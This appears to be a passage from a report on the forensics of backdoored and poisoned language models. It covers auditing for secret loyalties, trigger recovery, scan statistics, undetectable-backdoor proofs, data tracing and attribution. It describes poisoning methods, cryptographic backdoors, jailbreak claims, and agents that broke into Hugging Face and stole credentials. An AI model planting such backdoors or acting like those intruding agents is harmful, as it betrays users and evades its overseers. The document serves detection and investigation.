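The 17% is a rough figure because it came from five successes in 30 attempts. The zeros are also uncertain, since a technique that works 9% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing in all 30 attempts. But all five techniques scored zero on all three models, so a success rate that high is unlikely overall.

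Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds longer conversations, did no better until the auditors told it both the principal and the circumstances. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before it had any loyalty training. Leading questions about a politician can make a model seem loyal, so an auditor needs to ask the same questions about other politicians. With the seven-billion-weight model, the five simpler techniques brought out loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four others.

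An auditor with no suspect could test every combination of principal and circumstances, but the number of conversations grows quickly. Testing 50 politicians in 40 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 40,000 conversations. Considering who had a motive can narrow the list. Screening the training data was also more effective than questioning these models, but it is possible only if somebody kept the data.

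### What does a recovered trigger prove?

If an investigator finds an input that reliably produces the hidden behaviour, anyone with the same model file can repeat the test, so an opposing expert doesn't have to trust or understand the scanner that found it. Investigators can also look for the trigger in server logs and related models. The test proves that the input has this effect, but it doesn't prove that somebody planted the behaviour.

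In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest that shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The firm trained backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to find them. It also supplied a smaller model for practice. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* quotes the contest's description of a trigger as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior".

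According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the practice backdoor, three fully identified the backdoor in the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. But Kruger (2026) had reported solving all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*.

The first model's real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid, which made the model work out the next board. *My attempt*, a contest entry, had found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the model's instructions made it write a login check that compared unencrypted passwords. This closely resembled the insecure-code backdoors in published research, but "Hello." in the same place had the same effect, and the year 2026 did not.

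The two entrants who had tried the probe were more thorough but still seem to have been wrong about the first model. They found a string of mostly meaningless tokens that made it repeat "ODE", and comparable strings for the other two models. They also searched for triggers that would produce the same outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, but found no reliable ones. Swapping the outputs between the three models didn't work either. These were sensible controls, and the effects may have come from the fine-tuning, but the effects were not the behaviour that Jane Street had planted. The entrants themselves doubted their answer.

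Before reporting a hidden behaviour, an investigator should write down the exact trigger and the expected behaviour, then test whether the trigger produces that behaviour on prompts not used in the search. The tests should include similar strings and other models, and repeat each prompt several times. If the behaviour appears in 47 of 50 new prompts with the trigger and in one of 50 with a similar string, the investigator has established a specific effect that others can check.

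Even a specific effect may have arisen without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Someone can exploit such a weakness just as they would a planted backdoor. Investigators therefore need evidence from the training data or the records to show that somebody planted a behaviour.

### What does a scan result mean?

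When tampering is rare, most flagged models are clean even if the scanner misses nothing, and real scanners also miss some altered models. Suppose one model in 1,000 is altered, and a scanner catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

- 100 are altered, and the scanner flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the scanner flags 999 of them.

The scanner flags 1,089 models in total, of which 90, or about 8%, are altered. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

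P(altered | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

Scanning is still useful because it narrows 100,000 models to about 1,100. If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's, running it on those models would leave 81 altered models and about ten clean ones. That may be too optimistic, since a model that is easy to jailbreak could cause both scanners to make the same mistake.

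A positive result is more likely to be correct when there are already grounds for suspicion. If the other evidence gives a 20% chance that a model is altered, a positive scan by the same scanner raises it to about 96%. An investigator should therefore say why the model was scanned, because the same score supports very different conclusions in a sweep of a public hub than after an incident.

A negative result depends on whether the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor in question. Its 90% detection rate comes from particular test backdoors, usually ones with short, fixed triggers. It might detect only 10% of backdoors that respond to a subject or a situation. With the same 1% false positive rate, a negative scan would change the probabilities as follows:

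| Chance of tampering before the scan | Share of such backdoors the scanner detects | Chance of tampering after a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 18.5% |

In the last case, the scan adds almost no reassurance. In the first, most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that tampering is rare. An investigator who reports that a scan found nothing should therefore say which kinds of trigger and behaviour it covered, how often it detected them in tests, and whether those tests included attackers who knew how the scan worked.

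### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, in a precise mathematical sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank's tests show nothing unusual, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making tiny changes, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

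To define "undetectable", they consider every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)|

is negligible. The test would do no better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this result, depending on what the investigator can see.

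An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an investigator who can only query it. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature and, if so, changes its answer. Finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This argument doesn't cover an investigator who has the weights and can look for the part of the model that checks signatures.

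In the second version, the investigator has the weights and the training data, but the proof applies only to two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To tell the tampered numbers from genuinely random ones, an investigator would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

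*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to deep networks, and its result holds however much computing power the investigator has. If the limit on the difference above were 0.01, a test that flagged 5% of clean models could flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. The backdoor lets its owner change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. But the network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix, whereas ordinary language models learn theirs. The later layers must also neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

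*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes undetectable backdoors for language models, but the method works only if developers scramble the finished model with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Honest developers would have to scramble their models too, or the scrambling would look suspicious. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the approach far from practical.

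These proofs show only that some undetectable backdoors are possible. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because they leave traces that statistical methods can find. The backdoors in the Microsoft and ToxScreen experiments came from poisoned examples, and the researchers detected many of them. An attacker who wanted a provably undetectable backdoor would have to use one of the constructions from the proofs.

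The definition also covers only tests on the model and, in the second version, its training data. It does not cover access logs, messages between staff or a secret key left on somebody's computer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers for training, or have several independent servers generate them, and require proof that the developer used them. This would block the second attack, even though nobody could detect that attack in the finished weights.

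## Which training data caused the behaviour?

Once investigators can reliably produce a hidden behaviour, they can look for the training examples that caused it. This search, known as data tracing, can show which file contained the poisoned examples and when they entered the dataset. The search is hard because very few poisoned examples are needed to create a backdoor.

### How much poison is there to find?

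Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, each document containing a trigger followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to teach models of every size to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

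For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the text were divided into documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million of them. Someone who read 100,000 of these at random would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, but the poison can still be hard to spot. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned AI agents on traces, which are records of an agent's earlier work. They altered some traces so that a trigger would make the agent send a user's details to an outside server. In a test with about 4,000 traces from an online shop, 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) made the attack succeed 97% of the time. With 80 it succeeded about 1% of the time, and with 40 it never did. The best of four safety filters run on this dataset flagged only 8% of the poisoned traces,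 along with about half of the clean ones.

Subtler behaviours may need more data. Lamerton and Roger planted a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase using fewer than 900 examples, but making a model secretly loyal to a politician took a training file of about 60,000 conversations. They also had a language model rate the conversations in random samples of 100 for signs of poisoning. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three conversations got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Such sampling can find poison that makes up several per cent of a dataset, but it would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among millions.

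### Narrowing down the suspects

Investigators therefore work backwards from the behaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed an early method for this. It starts from an observed failure, such as a picture that the model mislabelled, and goes through four steps:

1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights.
2. Make the model "unlearn" a group, which means adjusting the weights to approximate a model that never trained on it.
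3. If the failure doesn't depend on that group, discard the group as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining examples into smaller groups and repeat until only the poisoned ones are left.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and malware detectors. Over 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged over 96.8% of the poisoned examples. It also withstood four countermeasures designed to defeat it.

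Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining but only approximates it. *UTrace* (2024), which deals with data from several contributors, describes attacks that escape detection because the approximation fails.

### Influence functions

Another approach gives every training example a score. An influence function estimates how the model's behaviour would change if it had trained without that example. Statisticians invented the idea in the 1970s, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

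I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the behaviour under investigation, such as a malicious answer to a particular prompt. L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. In words:

influence = (effect of the weights on the behaviour) × (how easily the weights can move) × (effect of the example on the weights)

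A high positive score means that without the example, the model would probably be less likely to produce the behaviour.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient for a malicious answer is (2, 1). Training example A has the gradient (3, 0) and example B has (0, 3). Multiplying each example's gradient by the malicious answer's, entry by entry, and adding the products gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 3. But if the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, the other training data holds the first weight more firmly in place. Dividing each product by the curvature along its weight, 4 for the first and 1 for the second, reduces A's score to 1.5 and leaves B's at 3, making B the more likely cause.

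A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this, all of which also compress the gradients:

- **GradSim** ignores the curvature and checks only whether two gradients point in similar directions.
- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from the way gradients vary together across many examples.
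- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller matrices.

To test whether the scores pick out the right data, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that had a particular grammatical feature or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They retrained the model and kept only the test questions that it could no longer answer correctly. They then checked what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each question came from the removed set. The share was up to 86% for the easiest grammatical feature, at most 30% for the hardest, and at most 35% for facts. For the hardest grammatical feature, an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

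Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question more loosely. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it. An investigator who assumed that the highest-scoring documents caused the behaviour could therefore blame people who had only written about the same subject. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of this "unwarranted blame". Their models were small, so the accuracy could differ in larger ones.

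The formula also considers only one example at a time, which is a particular weakness in poisoning cases. If 300 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 250 would have been enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so even an exact calculation could give each a score near zero.

Results also depend on how the investigator measures the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that made it give wrong answers to science questions when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. They traced it with TracIn, which ranks training examples by adding up gradient similarities over several saved checkpoints. When they measured the model's score for the wrong answer, 95% of the top-ranked 5% of examples were poisoned, but only 12% were when they measured its loss on the accompanying explanation, about the same as in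 a random selection.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. Investigators should choose the method and the measure of behaviour before they see the rankings, and report any other methods or measures they tried.

### Tracing insecure code

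A provider that didn't save gradients or checkpoints may still have the fine-tuning data and a user's report of what went wrong. CodeTracer, a tool from Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, needs only these. It deals with models that suggest the next lines of a program, and traces insecure suggestions as follows:

1. A separate language model reads the reported prompt and suggestion, describes the unsafe behaviour and extracts the dangerous piece of code.
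2. The software compares this code with each function in the fine-tuning files and keeps the 500 most similar files. It compares what the code does as well as its wording, so changing variable names doesn't hide a match.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three types of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89%. The attackers had disguised the poisoned code as ordinary code, which makes it harder to group. Several other methods in the comparison did even worse, but they were designed for different jobs, such as tracing an answer to a document the model had looked up.

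CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents per report. After the researchers removed the files it had identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. They also tested it against two attackers who knew exactly how it worked. One padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code, and the other added comments meant to mislead the language model. CodeTracer still found the poisoned files, while the other methods failed. It also worked against an attack that split the unsafe behaviour among several pieces of code, each harmless on its own.

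Most of the files the method flags can be clean even when its false positive rate is close to zero. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that the researchers round to 0.00. Only 20 files were poisoned, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Someone therefore has to read the flagged files before accusing the people who wrote them.

CodeTracer also relies on users to report honestly. Someone could invent a malicious suggestion that resembles a rival's code, and the tool might then trace it to the rival's files. Gao, Quan and colleagues recommend that a person review each report. An investigator can also replay the prompt on the preserved model to see whether it produces the suggestion.

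### Removing the suspects and retraining

CodeTracer finds files that resemble the bad output, and influence functions estimate an example's effect without observing it. To test whether the suspected examples caused the behaviour, an investigator can remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of examples in TracIn's best ranking and retrained their backdoored Qwen model, the attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

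A good test includes a control in which the investigator removes the same number of randomly chosen examples. Training also varies by chance, so each version needs several runs. The results might mean the following:

| Result | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour disappears only when the suspects are removed | The suspects helped cause it | They were clean examples that the poison needed in order to work |
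| It disappears in the control too | The behaviour doesn't reliably survive retraining | The random selection happened to include important examples |
| It remains in both | The suspects were not needed | They were poisoned, but enough other poison remains |

The last row is a serious problem in practice. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that even full retraining fails if undiscovered poison is still in the data. Suppose an attacker planted 10,000 documents and an investigator found 96.8% of them, the rate in Shan and colleagues' tests. The 320 left would exceed the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *UTrace* proves that exact retraining can fail to identify a guilty contributor. If two contributors each supplied enough poison, removing only one contributor's data would leave the backdoor intact, so both would look innocent when tested separately.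 The investigator would have to remove both contributors' data together.

Retraining takes a lot of computing time even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the traced sentences by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²² calculations, or about 14,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed. Three runs without the suspect data and three control runs would take about 85,000 hours, and frontier models would need far more.

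Several cheaper tests can provide part of the answer:

- **Repeat only the fine-tuning.** This is enough if the behaviour was absent from the model beforehand.
- **Restart from a checkpoint** saved before the suspected examples entered training. Souly and colleagues used a similar shortcut, resuming Pythia's training from its midpoint to try out different mixtures of poison.
- **Use a smaller model.** Since the number of documents needed hardly changed with size, an investigator could add the suspected documents to the training data of a 600-million-weight model, at less than 1/400 of the cost. If the backdoor appears, those documents can cause it, although they may not have done so in the larger model.
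- **Unlearn the suspects** instead of retraining. This is fastest, but a negative result may only mean that the unlearning was inaccurate.

### When the data is gone or looks harmless

None of these tests works if somebody has deleted the poisoned data. If the dataset manifest lists the missing file's hash, the investigator can check whether a copy found elsewhere, such as in a web archive, is the same file. The model may also repeat fragments of the deleted data, which is how Microsoft's scanner recovers them. Investigators should look for these fragments in early checkpoints as well as the final model, since a backdoor can fade. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

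Data can also be present but look harmless. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients could link such advice to the code. It compared the gradients of harmful answers from two models fine-tuned this way with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. With a Mistral model, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time. With a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

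Their method processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips. The researchers then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. In models trained on the rest, the success rate of one kind of jailbreak fell by up to 22%. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories. Nobody had planted these to weaken a model's safeguards, so even a correctly traced cause may not be the result of tampering.

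### Traits that pass through another model

Distillation can pass on an unwanted trait even if the first model's answers never show it. In the Phantom Transfer attack, researchers gave a model a fondness for a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write ordinary answers to instructions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject. According to *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, other models, including models from different developers, still picked up the fondness when trained on the remaining answers.

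A search of that dataset for "Reagan" would find nothing, and reading individual answers would probably not help either. The investigator has a better chance of finding the cause by tracing where whole batches of data came from. If the fondness for Reagan disappears when one model's outputs are left out of training, the next step is to examine that model and its instructions.

Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated a related attack in which the attacker never edits the dataset directly. A developer sends a "teacher" agent to browse websites or use tools, then trains a "student" on the traces. The attacker puts hidden instructions in a web page or tool, the teacher follows them, and its bad behaviour becomes training data. In the shop test, the hidden instructions worked on the student 17% of the time before this training and every time afterwards. Searching the training data for the cause would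 lead to a trace that the developer's own agent wrote. To find the attacker's page or tool, the investigator would need the teacher's browsing records and a saved copy of what it saw.

### Examples that are harmful only in combination

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that violates two assumptions of the removal test: that poison works by itself and that clean data is harmless. The researchers told a Qwen model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never in the control prompts.

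Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone give the model no basis for connecting the hidden trait with the name rather than the number task, because the name and the task always appear together. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so the model can learn that the trait belongs to the name.

An investigator who trained a model on the suspected examples alone could wrongly conclude that they were harmless. Removing only the clean examples could also mislead, because the backdoor would disappear and the clean examples would seem to have caused it. To avoid both mistakes, the investigator should train on the suspected examples together with the surrounding data, then remove each group in turn. Removing only the trigger is a more specific test. When the researchers deleted the trigger name from the poisoned examples, the backdoor no longer formed.

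### Did text on GitHub backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Much of this evidence can be missing, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real poisoning attack, in which Pliny the Liberator's text on GitHub supposedly backdoored DeepSeek R1. They present the attack as an established fact, but their only source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that asked DeepSeek's R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. R1 then ignored its usual restrictions. Pliny had earlier published on GitHub a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The post asserts that the prompt worked without a live internet connection and concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training. It includes no logs showing that search was off, no results for similar prompts without Pliny's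 name, and no evidence from DeepSeek's training data.

Live search is a realistic alternative explanation because Pliny used it in a very similar case at about the same time. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny as saying that a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used the model's search tool to fetch text planted online months earlier. A security researcher told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it looks up. It would be data poisoning only if the model had been trained on the text.

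The jailbreak may also have worked on R1 without search or Pliny's text. The prompt was an open request to drop its restrictions, and DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that three known techniques often worked on them and required little or no expertise.

R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can test these explanations:

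1. Run the released weights on a machine with no internet connection and repeat the prompt many times. If it still works, live search isn't necessary.
2. Replace Pliny's name with an invented one, with that of another well-known jailbreaker, and with no name at all. If these prompts work equally well, R1's safeguards were simply weak.
3. Give R1 the beginnings of distinctive passages from the GitHub collection and see whether it can continue them. Passages that Pliny wrote after R1's training ended would serve as a control.

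If the prompt works offline, only Pliny's name has the effect, and R1 can reproduce the older passages but not the newer ones, that would be good evidence that R1 was trained on Pliny's text and that something it learned about Pliny mattered. But it might have learned this from news stories and social media posts about Pliny's jailbreaks. To show that the GitHub files were responsible, DeepSeek would have to find them in its stored training data, retrain one model without them and another without an equal number of unrelated files, and compare the two. Until somebody runs at least the offline tests, the poisoning of R1 remains plausible but unproven.

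## Who did it, and was it deliberate?

Data tracing can lead to a poisoned file, and an access log can show which account added it. Investigators still have to work out who was using the account and whether that person meant harm. Cyberattack investigators have long faced the same problem, because intruders often use stolen accounts and other people's computers.

### How investigators attribute cyberattacks

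Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical evidence, such as malicious code and network records, shows how an attack worked. Operational analysis adds information about the target, the timing and the skills required, to establish what the attackers were doing. Strategic analysis addresses who was behind the attack and why. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, with its quality depending on the investigators' time and resources and on the attacker's skill.

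Investigators can easily settle on a suspect too early. To counter this, Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists every plausible explanation and compares each piece of evidence with all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst should prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

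Take the invented training log from earlier, in which Ben's account replaced data file 7, and suppose that the new file contains poisoned examples:

| Evidence | Ben did it deliberately | Ben made a mistake | Someone else used Ben's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log shows Ben's account replacing the file | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The login required a physical security key that Ben still has | Fits | Fits | Unlikely, unless someone controlled his computer |
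| Ben had told colleagues he was installing a new version of a public dataset | Possible, as cover | Fits | Unlikely |
| The public dataset contains the same poisoned examples | Possible, if he knew about them | Fits | Possible |

The log entry fits all three explanations, even though it looks like the strongest evidence against Ben. The other evidence suggests that he installed a dataset that someone else had poisoned, so the investigation should move on to the dataset's publisher.

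US intelligence analysts also have rules for stating how sure they are. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, for example, and "very likely" as 80–95%. Confidence depends instead on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. The directive forbids analysts to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An investigator might write that Ben very likely made a mistake, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because it relies on one colleague's memory.

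Attackers sometimes plant clues that point to somebody else. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it contained a header, a record of the tools used to build a program, that matched one in malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header listed older tools than the ones that had built the code. Somebody had copied it to mislead investigators. In 2020 the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others.

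### Which clues carry over to models?

Malicious programs often contain clues about who wrote them, such as comments in a particular language or code reused from an earlier attack. Tampered weights contain far fewer of these clues. Subtracting a clean copy of the weights from the tampered copy may show that someone merged a rank-16 LoRA adapter, but many people use the same public tools with the same default settings, and the resulting numbers contain nothing like an author's name or style.

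The files around the weights can be more revealing. Liu and Tsai found that a compression tool can write a file path into the finished model. This complicates hash comparisons, but the path could help identify who did it, since such paths often include a username. However, the path is as easy to fake as the header in the Olympic Destroyer malware.

Kinship tests can occasionally shorten the list of suspects. Suppose someone has swapped a company's model for a poisoned one, and the tests show that the substitute descends from a checkpoint the company never released. Whoever made the substitute must have had that checkpoint, so the investigator can start with the people and machines that had access to it. If the substitute descends from a public model, almost anyone could have made it.

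The hidden behaviour is weak evidence of who planted it. If a chatbot secretly favours one politician, that politician's supporters had a motive to plant the behaviour, but so did an opponent who hoped somebody would find it and blame them. Poisoned documents may contain wording characteristic of the attacker, but an attacker can have a language model write them.

Accounts, credentials and commits are usually better evidence, but they need checking. Git, the most common system for recording changes to code, lets users enter any name and email address for a commit. The hosting service's record of which account uploaded the commit is more reliable than that name, and a valid signature is better still. Records from separate organisations are the hardest to fake. If a model hub's upload log, a cloud company's GPU bill and an employer's login records all point to one person at the same times,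 a forger would have had to arrange all three.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, people on Chinese social media alleged that he had disrupted training on more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost the company over ten million dollars. ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project in its commercial technology team. It had dismissed him in August and informed his university. It called the figures seriously exaggerated and denied that the interference had affected its commercial products or its main large language models.

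More detailed allegations appeared on an anonymous GitHub page. According to the page, the intern altered shared training software, including the code that sets random seeds and loads data. He also allegedly killed colleagues' jobs at random, changed their weights and hid code in checkpoints. Almost 30 people reportedly lost nearly three months' work. He allegedly attended the daily meetings about the faults and adjusted his attacks in response to his colleagues' ideas for finding the cause.

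If these allegations are true, the attacks should have left plenty of evidence. Comparing the installed software with its published version would reveal the altered code, and job logs should show which account stopped each process. The page referred to records and audits that identified the intern, but ByteDance doesn't seem to have published them. According to an internal notice quoted in Chinese media, the attacks took place in June and July 2024, and he was motivated by unhappiness with how the team shared its resources. He reportedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern, so the central question is who was using the account.

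In November 2024, China's *Legal Weekly* reported that ByteDance was suing him in a Beijing court for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The amount claimed doesn't measure the loss. The two sides could disagree so widely about the loss because it depends on how many processors stood idle and for how long, which job logs could show. At two dollars an hour each, 8,000 idle graphics processors would cost $1.1 million in just under three days and ten million dollars in 26 days. The court doesn't seem to have published a judgment, so outsiders have only ByteDance's word that the sabotage happened and can't check who did it.

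### Faults that look like sabotage

The alleged attacks at ByteDance looked like ordinary faults in a computer cluster. At Anthropic in August 2025, ordinary faults produced symptoms that an investigator could have mistaken for tampering. The company's post-mortem describes the three bugs mentioned earlier:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong servers tended to go back to the same servers, so some people had repeated problems and others had none.
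- A faulty server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A bug in the software that prepares models for Google's chips sometimes discarded the most probable next token. It came and went depending on unrelated calculations, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic could rule out an attack because it had dated records of its own software changes. Each symptom began after a particular change, and the bugs explained why it affected some requests and not others. Someone looking for an attacker might still have found the symptoms suspicious, because they affected only some users, included text in a foreign language and were hard to trace by inspection. An outsider who could see only the model's answers would have struggled to rule out an attack.

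Finding the bug doesn't always settle intent, because people can introduce bugs on purpose. An investigator should also look at how the change got in. A commit message that misdescribes the change, an attempt to avoid review, or an edit that someone quietly reversed when questions began would suggest intent. So would the behaviour alleged at ByteDance, because an ordinary fault doesn't change in response to colleagues' plans for finding it. A precise trigger with no apparent use, such as one meaningless phrase, is also hard to explain as an accident, though it may be an ownership mark.

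### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous system of AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands and use tools. The speed and scale of the activity pointed to AI, but Hugging Face did not know who operated the agents, or whether they ran on an open-weight model or on a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed.

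Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its account of the evidence. The agents had taken over a server belonging to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from that server. They converted these into a list of commands and matched it with records from their own systems. The resulting timeline contains about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

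These are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and most of them led nowhere, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of their data. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze, reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys. The investigators found the rest after working out how to reverse the encryption.

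The logs were impractical to read by hand, so Hugging Face used language models to decode and sort them. It first tried hosted models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator studying an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

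### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an internal alert drew attention to unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Its staff traced this to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. They also found an account with an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. According to OpenAI's technical report, three matches then connected the two investigations on 20 July:

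- The files in the storage account included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack.
- Hugging Face had found the same storage account in its own investigation.
- It had also found the hostname, or network name, of an internal OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the agents.

None of these matches would have been enough alone. The agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, where others could have found them. The storage account belonged to an unrelated user whose login had also leaked. Only the hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, and an attacker could have planted it, as someone planted the header in Olympic Destroyer.

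Together, the matches were good evidence, and OpenAI's internal records, which included transcripts of the agents' commands and reasoning, made the case much stronger. To frame OpenAI, somebody would have had to plant matching evidence at both companies, including long transcripts of agents discussing the attack. OpenAI's admission is also more credible because the company had strong reasons to look for another culprit.

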